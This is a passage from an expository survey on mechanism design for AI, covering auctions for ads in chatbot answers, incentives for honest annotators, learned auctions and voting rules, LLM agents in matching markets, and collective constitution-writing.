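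A sequential auction gives advertisers new opportunities to lie, because one could wait until the text becomes favourable and then change its reports. Liu and colleagues prove that honesty remains a dominant strategy at every step for an advertiser that has been honest so far. Total welfare, including the drift penalty, falls short of the best possible by at most the penalty's weight times $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of advertisers ($\log n$ is about 2.3 for ten advertisers). The proof assumes that honest reports are accurate, but in practice the platform would estimate the advertisers' reports with a trained model.

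*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the computation VCG requires. The method searches for the best outcome and the payments together, instead of first choosing an ad and then working out what would have happened without each advertiser.

| Mechanism | What bids influence | Is an honest bid best? | Main condition or cost |
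|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | Each token | Yes, if value rises in proportion to the shift in probability | Advertisers must submit honest models |
| Soumalias and colleagues | The whole answer | Yes | Computing costs rise with the number of advertisers |
| Zhao and colleagues | The whole answer | Only for advertisers with a target return | Training must come close to the ideal rule |
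| Han and Dai | The source of each segment | Yes | Relevance must predict clicks |
| Liu and colleagues | Each token, with one eventual winner | Yes, at every step | The platform must estimate the value of unfinished texts |

Evidence that these auctions work comes from demonstrations and simulations. Zhao and colleagues reported that companies placed ads in fixed slots outside the chatbot's answer, where ordinary auctions still work. Duetting and Zuo say their examples are hypothetical and are not announcements of changes to Google Ads.

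### Paying annotators for effort and honesty

The developer pays annotators, rather than the other way around, and the easiest way for them to cheat is to click without reading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that annotators may also be strategic or ideologically motivated.

One remedy is to mix in "golden" questions, whose answers the developer already knows, and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Those who answered all the golden questions correctly were also more accurate on the other questions. The trial shows that golden questions can identify careful annotators, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

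Golden questions need correct answers, which don't exist for matters of taste or values. Peer prediction doesn't need them because it compares people's answers with one another. The simplest version rewards agreement, but annotators can all earn the reward by always choosing the first response, and it penalizes people with minority preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer a direct answer and matching a random peer pays $1, someone who prefers the hedged answer can expect 30 cents for answering honestly and 70 cents for lying.

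In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) combine a bonus with a penalty to deal with blind agreement. For example, suppose one annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The first annotator earns $1 if they and the second both choose the first-named response or both choose the second-named one, and loses $1 if they match the third in the same way.

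An annotator who finds A better than B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so they should expect C to do better against B than against A. If all rankings of the three are initially equally likely and each annotator judges a pair correctly 80% of the time, the second annotator will choose C over B 56% of the time, and the third will choose C over A 44% of the time. An honest answer earns 12 cents on average, and a dishonest one loses 12 cents. If everyone always chooses the first-named response, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their assumptions, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

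The example works because each annotator's opinion is evidence about what the others think. If everyone already knows that 70% of the population prefers direct answers, and knows the split on every other pair too, annotators learn nothing new about their peers from their own preferences. People in the majority and the minority then expect the same payment for any given answer, so no payment based only on comparing annotators' answers can make both groups strictly prefer to be honest. Peer prediction is therefore weakest where annotators belong to opposing camps whose views are already well known, as they often do on political questions.

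*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The paper argues that it is unrealistic to assume all participants start with the same beliefs, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for the differences. This result is useful when people expect different things of their peers, but an honest answer must still help predict what those peers will report.

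*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings. Its mechanism pays each person according to how many pairs of options they and one random peer put in the same order. Honesty then gives the best chance of reaching any given level of payment. The proof covers the Mallows model, in which everyone's ranking is a noisy copy of one central ranking, and similar models. The 100 annotators in the earlier example don't fit the Mallows model, because they form two camps with different rankings.

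Honesty should improve an annotator's chance of reaching every level of payment, not just raise the average payment. If a company gives a bonus only to people who score above a threshold, an annotator might report dishonestly, accepting a lower average score for a better chance of crossing it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no existing mechanism ruled this out without strong assumptions. Turning scores into lottery tickets for a fixed prize solves the problem but makes payments a less reliable guide to how well someone worked.

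Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators' effort and honesty together, using assumptions that match those of reward modelling. They want a scheme that rewards effort, makes honest reporting an equilibrium and rules out equilibria in which annotators answer without informing themselves. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has these properties.

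Occasional checks may work better than any of these schemes. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, describes research on peer grading in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, checks some answers. If a person's answer is checked, their reward depends on whether they agree with the evaluator. Otherwise, the reward is fixed. This rule gave stronger incentives with fewer checks than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms. For contested questions, though, a developer would have to decide whose judgment counts as the truth, which is what collecting diverse feedback should determine.

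These schemes also treat payment as the annotator's only motive. An annotator who wants to change the model will lie if the change is worth more to them than the lost bonus. A small bonus may be enough to keep a lone annotator honest, but an organised group has more to gain from lying.

### Rewarding accuracy with influence

A platform can use that desire for influence as the reward. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a navigation service that keeps updating a language model with reports from drivers. Each driver reports the probability of an event, such as congestion on a certain road. The platform averages the reports, giving some drivers more weight than others, and later learns the truth from sensors in the road.

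The rule for updating the weights determines whether drivers are honest. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a driver gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congestion, 0 for none), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who believes congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 if they report 60%, but 0.6 if they exaggerate and report 80%.

Hao and Duan instead reduce each weight in proportion to the squared error. For a single question per round, the rule is

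$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,(\hat p_i^t - p^t)^2\right)$$

where $\hat p_i^t$ is the driver's report, $p^t$ is the truth and $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. The driver who believes 60% now expects a squared error of 0.24 from an honest report and 0.28 from reporting 80%. The expected squared error is always smallest for an honest report. Hedge, a standard learning method that shrinks weights exponentially, lacks this property, so exaggeration can pay under it.

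The median also does badly here. It never gives more weight to the most accurate driver, so its average error need not approach that driver's, even if everyone is honest. Under Hao and Duan's rule, the total squared error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best of $N$ drivers by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

The average excess per round therefore shrinks slowly towards zero. With 50 drivers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.13 per round. With weekly updates, which Hao and Duan give as an example, it would still be about 0.58 after a year. That bound is too loose to be useful, because always reporting 50% gives an error of only 0.25. It would take about 34 years of weekly updates to fall to 0.1. Actual performance may be much better than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees little unless updates are frequent.

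The proof also assumes that drivers care about their own weight, but their influence depends on how that weight compares with everyone else's. Most importantly, the method works only if the platform can later check the truth. This is possible for traffic reports and other facts, but a developer has no sensor to measure whether a chatbot should give a direct answer or a hedged one.

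## Can machines design voting rules and markets, and do these work when AI agents take part?

People designed the payment rules in the previous section by hand and then proved that being honest is in participants' interest. For many institutions, nobody has managed this. In automated mechanism design, the designer states a goal and some constraints, such as strategyproofness, and a computer searches for rules that satisfy them.

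### Searching for an auction

Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how the seller of a single item can earn as much as possible. If two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a Vickrey auction earns 1/3 on average. A minimum price of 0.5 raises this to 5/12, the most that any strategyproof auction can earn, although the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. For two bidders and two items, the best auction was still unknown in January 2026, as You, Zhuang and colleagues noted in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026).

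In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed treating every allocation and payment as an unknown in a linear program. The number of unknowns grows very quickly. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, each bidder has 125 possible sets of values, which makes 15,625 combinations of bids. The computer must choose six allocation probabilities and two payments for each combination, or 125,000 numbers in all. It must also check each bidder's 125 possible reports in every combination, which gives about 3.9 million constraints. Dütting, Feng and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve this case in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017).

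Their own system, RegretNet, replaces the table of unknowns with two neural networks that take the bids as input. The allocation network gives each bidder a probability of receiving each item and can also leave an item unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the reported value of what they expect to receive, so an honest bidder never expects to pay more than the items are worth to them.

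These networks guarantee that honest bidders don't lose by taking part, but they don't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Training encourages honesty by penalising regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying. In a first-price auction, for example, an honest bidder with a value of 0.8 who faces a rival bid of 0.5 wins, pays 0.8 and gains nothing. A bid just above 0.5 would have gained almost 0.3, so the regret is 0.3. In a Vickrey auction it is zero. For networks with parameters $w$, bidder $i$'s expected regret is

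$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(w) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_{v_i'} u_i^w\big(v_i;(v_i', v_{-i})\big) - u_i^w\big(v_i;(v_i, v_{-i})\big)\right]$$

where $v_i$ is the bidder's true value, $v_i'$ is a possible lie, $v_{-i}$ stands for the other bids, and $u_i^w$ is the bidder's gain after payment. If every set of values can occur, the auction is strategyproof exactly when everyone's expected regret is zero. A standard way to pursue high revenue and zero regret together is to minimise

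$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_v\left[p_i^w(v)\right] + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{rgt}_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \mathrm{rgt}_i(w)^2$$

where $p_i^w$ is bidder $i$'s payment, and $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the size of the penalty. Training alternates between two steps. It first looks for each bidder's most profitable lie, then adjusts the networks to earn more and to make those lies less profitable. The weights $\lambda_i$ keep rising for as long as any regret remains.

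RegretNet came very close to essentially all the optimal multi-item auctions that economists had derived over several decades. It also found auctions for five bidders and ten items that earned more than strong baselines. On the problem that took the linear program 69 hours, it found an auction with lower regret in just over nine hours.

### Why measured regret can be too low

To calculate regret exactly, the designer has to find the lie that gains a bidder the most. If a bidder can name any of 1,000 values for each of ten items, there are $10^{30}$ possible reports. Researchers therefore start from a few random lies and improve each one in small steps until the bidder's gain stops rising. If this search misses the best lie, it underestimates regret, and the auction appears to give bidders less incentive to lie than it does.

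You et al. tested three auction networks with three bidders and ten items, using the search settings each network's designers had chosen. The table gives the regret they found, in thousandths, on a scale where each item is worth at most 1.

| Search settings used | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
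| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer, a network introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), had 28 times as much measured regret under ALGnet's search settings as under its own, which used a single random starting point. But ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the known regret in RegretNet. A low figure therefore shows only that a particular search failed to find a more profitable lie. A longer search can find more regret but takes much more time. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, measured regret was 0.00015 after three hours of searching and 0.0052 after 217 hours.

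Hidden regret also makes revenue figures unreliable, because researchers calculate revenue as if everyone bids honestly. In a first-price auction with the two bidders above, honest bids would bring in 2/3 on average, twice as much as a Vickrey auction. But each bidder does better by bidding half their value, and revenue then falls to 1/3.

You et al. propose changing a bidder's report on one item at a time, which requires 10,000 checks instead of $10^{30}$. The largest gain found this way is a lower bound on the true regret, so the method can show that an auction is not strategyproof but can't prove that it is. You et al. then use the best single-item lies as starting points for the usual search.

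Strategyproofness can be checked exactly in small auctions. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) used a solver to confirm that every RegretNet auction in its results was strategyproof. For one set of ten auctions, such checks took between 21 and 100 minutes. So penalising regret can work, but it is hard to verify that it has worked in auctions with many items, where designers most need help.

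### Building honesty into the network

Another approach is to use a network that can only produce strategyproof auctions. The menus that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe make this possible, because a bidder cannot get a better entry by lying.

For a single bidder, a network called RochetNet learns the menu itself. Entry $k$ offers the items with probabilities $x_k$ at a price $t_k$, and a bidder with values $v$ gets the entry that achieves

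$$u(v) = \max_k\,(x_k \cdot v - t_k)$$

For one bidder and two items with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best menu offers either item for about 0.67 or both for about 0.86. Someone who values the items at 0.7 and 0.3 buys both and gains 0.14. If they claim the second item is worthless to them, they get only the first and gain 0.03. Training can change the menu's options and prices, but reporting values honestly remains the best strategy at every stage.

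With several bidders, each one's menu can depend on the others' bids, and two bidders may then choose the same item. *GemNet* (2024) transforms the learned menus so that all bidders can have their best choice at once. It is exactly strategyproof and earned more than earlier strategyproof methods. But it covers only bidders who want at most one item or whose values for separate items add up, so it leaves out someone who wants a left shoe only if they also get the right one. An and Du describe this as a general trade-off, in which methods with built-in guarantees cover a narrower range of mechanisms and depend on assumptions about the bidders.

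### Learned voting rules

A neural network can also learn a voting rule. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) trained three kinds of network to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland in simulated elections with up to 77 voters and seven options. They then tested whether the networks had also learned the axioms these rules satisfy.

All three voting rules are anonymous, so it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. They are also neutral, so if the options swap names, the winner's name changes accordingly. The networks often violated both axioms, even when they predicted winners well. One network trained on plurality got the exact result wrong in 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%. If such a network ran an election, a candidate could lose because of their position on the list.

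Part of this gap exists because the test is strict. Hornischer and Terzopoulou renamed the options in 50 random ways and counted a violation if the result changed even once. If there are many options and mistakes are independent, a network that is right 99% of the time would still fail on about 40% of profiles. This explains how a network can be both accurate and biased, but it doesn't make the bias harmless. The networks did better on unanimity and never elected an option that everyone ranked below some other option.

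Changing the design of the network fixed the problem, but training on extra copies of elections with the names changed did not, since the same number of fresh elections worked at least as well. One of the three kinds of network converts each ballot to a list of numbers and averages the lists, so it can't take account of who cast which ballot. To make it neutral as well, Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran it on every possible renaming of the options and averaged the results. This takes 120 runs for five options, but more than three million for ten.

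They also trained networks by penalising violations of the axioms directly, without giving them an existing rule to imitate. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score. The table compares the best of these networks with known rules in elections where every ranking is equally likely. All the rules in the table are anonymous, neutral and respect unanimity.

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Satisfies independence | Average over five axioms |
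|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2% | 28.5% | 81.8% |
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Learned rule | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

The learned rule beats Borda on both axioms where they differ, and it disagrees with every known rule in the comparison in at least about 9% of elections. However, Stable Voting, a recent rule designed by people, does slightly better, and people can follow its steps. The average also counts every axiom equally, and someone who insists on electing Condorcet winners would reject the learned rule whatever its average.

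Networks can also learn a rule that nobody intended. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite an experiment by Burka and colleagues in which a network trained on plurality results with seven voters and three options agreed with plurality 86% of the time and with Borda 95% of the time. It was trained on at most 3,000 elections, and later networks trained on more data imitated plurality almost perfectly. Reward models also tend towards Borda, though for a different reason.

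### A learned rule for sharing money

The mechanisms described so far faced only simulated participants. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a learned mechanism on people. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins per round, while the other three each receive between 2 and 10, depending on the version of the game.

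If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to each of the four players. The group gains 0.6 coins but the contributor loses 0.6, so contributions tend to fall over time. Koster and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One pays players in proportion to what they contribute, and the other in proportion to the share of their own coins that they contribute. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the others, who have 4 each, contribute 4, 2 and 2. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8.

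| Rule | Rich player (gives 5 of 10) | Poorer player (gives 4 of 4) | Each of the other two (gives 2 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| By contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

The second rule gives everyone a reason to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. The third rewards poorer players for their effort, but here the rich player gets back less than they put in. If the others' contributions stayed the same, the rich player would do best in this round by giving nothing.

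To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people's contributions in earlier games. These simulated players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to their initial coins. The researchers then trained another network to divide the fund to win as many of these votes as possible. They tested the resulting rule on people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process. The method resembles RLHF, with simulated voters in place of a reward model.

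In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a bonus round. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes. This is a random dictatorship, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

| Rival | Voters | Share who preferred the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66% |
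| By contribution | 740 | 61% |
| By share of own coins | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The learned rule was close to the rule based on the share of their own coins that players contributed, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. When inequality was greatest, the learned rule had no reliable advantage over that rule and won 47% of the votes.

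These results are good, but they come from a small game with modest stakes. The players were online workers in Britain and the United States who earned up to £8 and learned each rule by playing under it. The experiment doesn't show how people would vote on a tax system after hearing arguments and forming parties, when they would have to live with the result for years.

### Later experiments with people and simulations

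*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) extends the method to a resource that people can exhaust. A planner hands out resources from a common pool, and each player decides whether to keep their share or return some of it with interest. The learned planner gave out more when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had returned little. People produced a larger surplus under it than under unconditional sharing or a simple rule that rewards cooperation, and the gains were roughly equal among players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies networks of such pools, but only with simulated players.

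Simulated players can be misleading. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses the AI Economist, a system that set taxes in a simulated economy. Its rates were above 50% for every income level and reached 80% on lower incomes, which few voters would accept. An early test with human volunteers had equivocal results. The rule for rational players in the table above failed for a similar reason. It gave most of the money to the three poorer players, but the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

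Designers therefore need a realistic model of how people will behave under a rule before anyone has used it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe how to build the rule and the model together. Researchers start with a random rule, let people play under it twice and vote on which game they preferred, and use the votes to train a slightly better rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

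### Who chooses the objective

All these systems need a number to maximise. RegretNet maximises revenue, which may mean leaving an item unsold even when a bidder wants it. The AI Economist maximised total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Koster and colleagues maximised votes to avoid imposing researchers' own idea of fairness, although counting votes equally and ignoring how strongly people feel is also a position on fairness.

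In the game Koster and colleagues used, three poorer players could always outvote the rich one. The learned rule could not simply take the rich player's money, because that player could stop contributing. This threat protected the minority, whose interests counted in the objective only as a single vote. A minority with nothing to withhold would have no such protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding safeguards to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how much weight to give them.

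Tacchetti and colleagues call this the problem of group alignment. Researchers must choose whom to sample and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, as RLHF developers must. A better search algorithm cannot make these choices, because it needs an objective before it can start. People who know that their behaviour will train a mechanism can also act strategically to influence the result, and current training methods do not guarantee protection against this.

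### Matching markets with AI agents

Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that learning AI systems have also participated in mechanisms since 2023. People might soon ask an AI agent to apply for jobs or school places on their behalf. Classical theory assumes that participants understand the rules and pursue their interests, which real people often fail to do. Do AI agents fit this assumption better?

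Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this in simulated markets with five applicants and five places, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent received a list of preferences and knew everyone else's, which made profitable lies easier to find. The prompts explained the procedure but did not name the mechanism or reveal whether honesty was the best strategy. The researchers tried five sets of preferences and described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries. They ran each combination 100 times, totalling 21,000 markets.

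The rules for assigning students to schools can encourage or discourage lying. For example, say schools X and Y have one place each. Ana and Ben prefer X to Y, while Cleo prefers Y. X ranks Ben first, and Y ranks Ana first. Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final at once. If Ana honestly applies to X first, she loses to Ben and then finds that Cleo has taken Y, so she does better to list Y first. Under deferred acceptance, schools accept students only provisionally. Y drops Cleo when Ana applies, so Ana loses nothing by trying X first.

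Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for applicants. It is also stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. However, it can leave applicants with places they would all like to swap. An adjusted version fixes this by cancelling claims that block other applicants without helping their holders, but it sometimes lets applicants gain by lying. Two other mechanisms are strategyproof but not stable. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order to choose from the remaining places. In top trading cycles, they trade their priorities at different schools.

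| Mechanism | Can applicants gain by lying? | Honest reports by AI agents | Honest reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | Yes | Much lower than the others | Widespread misreporting |

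The first two rows are the most comparable because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from an experiment with people. The agents were more honest than people under both mechanisms. Agents were more honest under the mechanism where honesty is always best than under the adjusted version, which doesn't guarantee this, while the reverse was true of people.

Formal mechanisms generally did better than free negotiation, in which the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of runs under every condition. Negotiators whom the system paired at random reached one in at most 60% of runs under any condition. Negotiators who could choose their partners did as well as the mechanisms for only some sets of preferences.

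### What honest agents change

These results are encouraging for strategyproof institutions, because the agents mostly listed their true preferences without being told that this was safe. Advisers and school districts have spent years trying to convince parents of the same thing. The results are less encouraging for institutions that work only because people don't notice how to exploit them. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that lied often got a better place, sometimes at the expense of others. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets for people.

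But the agents were not perfectly rational. They sometimes lied under top trading cycles, where lying can't help, and their lies under adjusted deferred acceptance often backfired. GPT was also less honest when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, though the rules and preferences were identical. Strategyproofness theorems can't predict this difference, because the story around the market plays no part in them.

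The agents' honesty may also depend on their training data. Some mentioned mechanisms by name, along with the best strategies for them, without prompting, presumably because textbooks discuss them. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers should publish explanations of their mechanisms so that future models learn them. This would help with well-known rules, but textbooks don't cover the menus and networks that a computer invents. Nobody has yet shown that agents would bid honestly in an unfamiliar learned auction, even if it is strategyproof.

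Both models are older, and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off. A stronger model might tell fewer lies that gain nothing and find more that improve its result. The study also gave each agent a complete list of its preferences. A real agent would first have to find out what its user wants, and if it guessed wrong, reporting that guess honestly could still get the user the wrong school. If many families used the same model, its mistakes could affect all their applications at once.

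### Auctions, negotiations and votes

Repeated auctions also let bidders learn to collude. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations in which bidding programs that learned by trial and error colluded more often in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. As with VCG, strategyproofness doesn't rule out collusion.

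Hoshino and colleagues also review experiments on negotiation. In a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, warm agents reached more agreements and left their counterparts more satisfied, but earned less than dominant ones. In a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues, 3,552 people played classic economic games. They were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew they were playing with a language model, so an agent may get its user a worse deal because the other side knows it is an AI.

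AI can make elections easier to manipulate. As Hornischer and Terzopoulou report, Wesley Holliday and colleagues trained neural networks to vote strategically in elections with up to six options and 21 voters. Large enough networks learned to manipulate every rule tested, even when they knew only which option would win each head-to-head vote. Some rules were harder to exploit than plurality and Borda. These results weaken the hope that computational difficulty will protect voting rules from manipulation, at least in small elections.

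Language models can also distort a vote without voting strategically. Yang and colleagues compared 180 human voters with GPT-4 and other models standing in for them. The models' votes changed with the order of the options and with the ID number assigned to each simulated voter. A neutral and anonymous voting rule can't correct this, because the bias is already in the ballots.

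## Must everyone share one model, and if so, how can a group write its rules?

A company can give every user a different chatbot, so its users don't have to settle every disagreement the way a city must when it can build only one bridge at a given spot. We should therefore ask which disagreements a group has to settle before asking how it should settle them.

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the 51 who prefer the direct answer may like the hedged one almost as much. Total utility is then about 95 if everyone shares the hedged answer, and 100 if each person gets their favourite. When each person gets their own answer, users also have no reason to misreport their tastes, because doing so would make only their own answers worse.

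### Personalised models and other people

Few users give enough feedback to fit a reward model of their own. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place all users in a shared low-dimensional space, for example by giving each user different weights on a common set of reward components. A handful of choices is then enough to estimate a new user's position in that space.

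Personalisation works if a response affects only the person who reads it. But someone who asks for fake restaurant reviews or a threatening letter may be delighted with the result, and the people it harms have no say in how that user's model behaves. In the example, suppose the 49 are harmed when the 51 get direct answers. If the harm to each of the 49 is greater than about 0.1, the shared hedged answer is better in total than personalisation.

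People may also care what others receive even if it does them no harm. The theorem by Amartya Sen that Mishra applied to RLHF shows why this is a problem. Suppose a model can tell a crude joke to a prudish user, to a user who enjoys such jokes, or to nobody. The prudish user would most like nobody to hear it, but would rather hear it than let the other user enjoy it. The other user would most like the prudish user to hear it, but would rather hear it than have nobody hear it.

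Suppose a model can tell a joke to a prudish user, to another user, or to nobody. If each user has the final say over their own chat, telling nobody beats telling the prudish user, and telling the other user beats telling nobody. Yet both users would rather the prudish one heard the joke than the other. Whatever the model does, it violates either someone's right to decide about their own chat or a unanimous preference. A developer can avoid this conflict by ignoring preferences about other people's chats, but must then decide which complaints are about harm and which are about taste.

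Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe, which has led to calls to limit it. A company that personalises its models therefore still needs some shared rules, including limits that apply to every user and a default for users it knows nothing about.

### A few reward models instead of one

A developer can also train a small set of models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit several reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who do. If $\hat p$ is that weight and $P$ is the share of annotators, the calibration error is

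$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\right)^2\right]$$

Two reward models are enough for the 100 annotators. One uses the ranking of the 51 and has a weight of 0.51, and the other uses the ranking of the 49 and has a weight of 0.49. Together they have a calibration error of zero, whereas a single ranking has an error of at least 0.16.

The developer trains one language model on each reward model. The system can then show users several answers, merge them into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Random choice would give the direct answer 51% of the time and the hedged one 49%, which is the proportional result that Xiao and colleagues proposed.

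The set can be small. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and use their true preferences as reward functions, the expected error is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 annotators keep it to at most 0.01. In practice the developer doesn't know anyone's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the previous ones.

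The experiments used four data sets and reward models built on Llama 3, a small open model. Two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that picks a definite winner in each pair, and the gains levelled off at about six. But that benchmark is easy to beat. For the 100 annotators, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit has an error of only about 0.03 if we read its scores as probabilities. Its main weakness is that policy optimisation maximises a single score, so the trained model mostly hedges.

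Calibration does not require the developer to know who gave which label, but this also limits what it can achieve. Suppose every ranking of A, B and C is equally common, so each pair splits evenly. A set of two equally weighted reward models, one ranking A over B over C and the other C over B over A, is perfectly calibrated. But a third of the population likes B best, and neither model ranks it first.

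A set could also include a reward model that almost nobody agrees with. Halpern and colleagues prove that the developer can remove such outliers without losing much calibration, but the bound is loose. For example, if the calibration error is 0.0025 and the most typical reward function disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time, the theorem guarantees only that reward models that disagree more than half the time have at most half the weight.

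Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set partly because it avoids the echo chambers that full personalisation might create. They also acknowledge that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a faithful copy of the public's disagreement, but somebody has to decide which questions those are.

### Voting on principles instead of responses

People can express shared limits more easily in words than through thousands of comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels in part of the training. A group that wants to control the model has to agree on perhaps a hundred sentences, which anyone can read and criticise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a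 major advantage over RLHF, which relies on opaque choices by crowdworkers.

A vote on principles can give a different result from a vote on responses. Suppose a third of the public thinks a chatbot may both discuss politics and state opinions. Another third thinks it may discuss politics but should never state opinions. The rest think it may state opinions, for instance about films, but should not discuss politics. Each permission has the support of two thirds, so both enter the constitution, and the model can then state political opinions, which only one third of the public wants.

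Principles also leave room for interpretation. When two of them conflict, the model may rank them in a way voters did not expect. *C3AI* (2025) reports that, as of early 2025, nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to let the public write a constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable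 entries, which left 275 statements, including 21 they had written themselves as examples.

Polis divides participants into groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two, one about twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

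They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included, while one with about the same overall support, but split as 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller, scores 0.67 and is left out.

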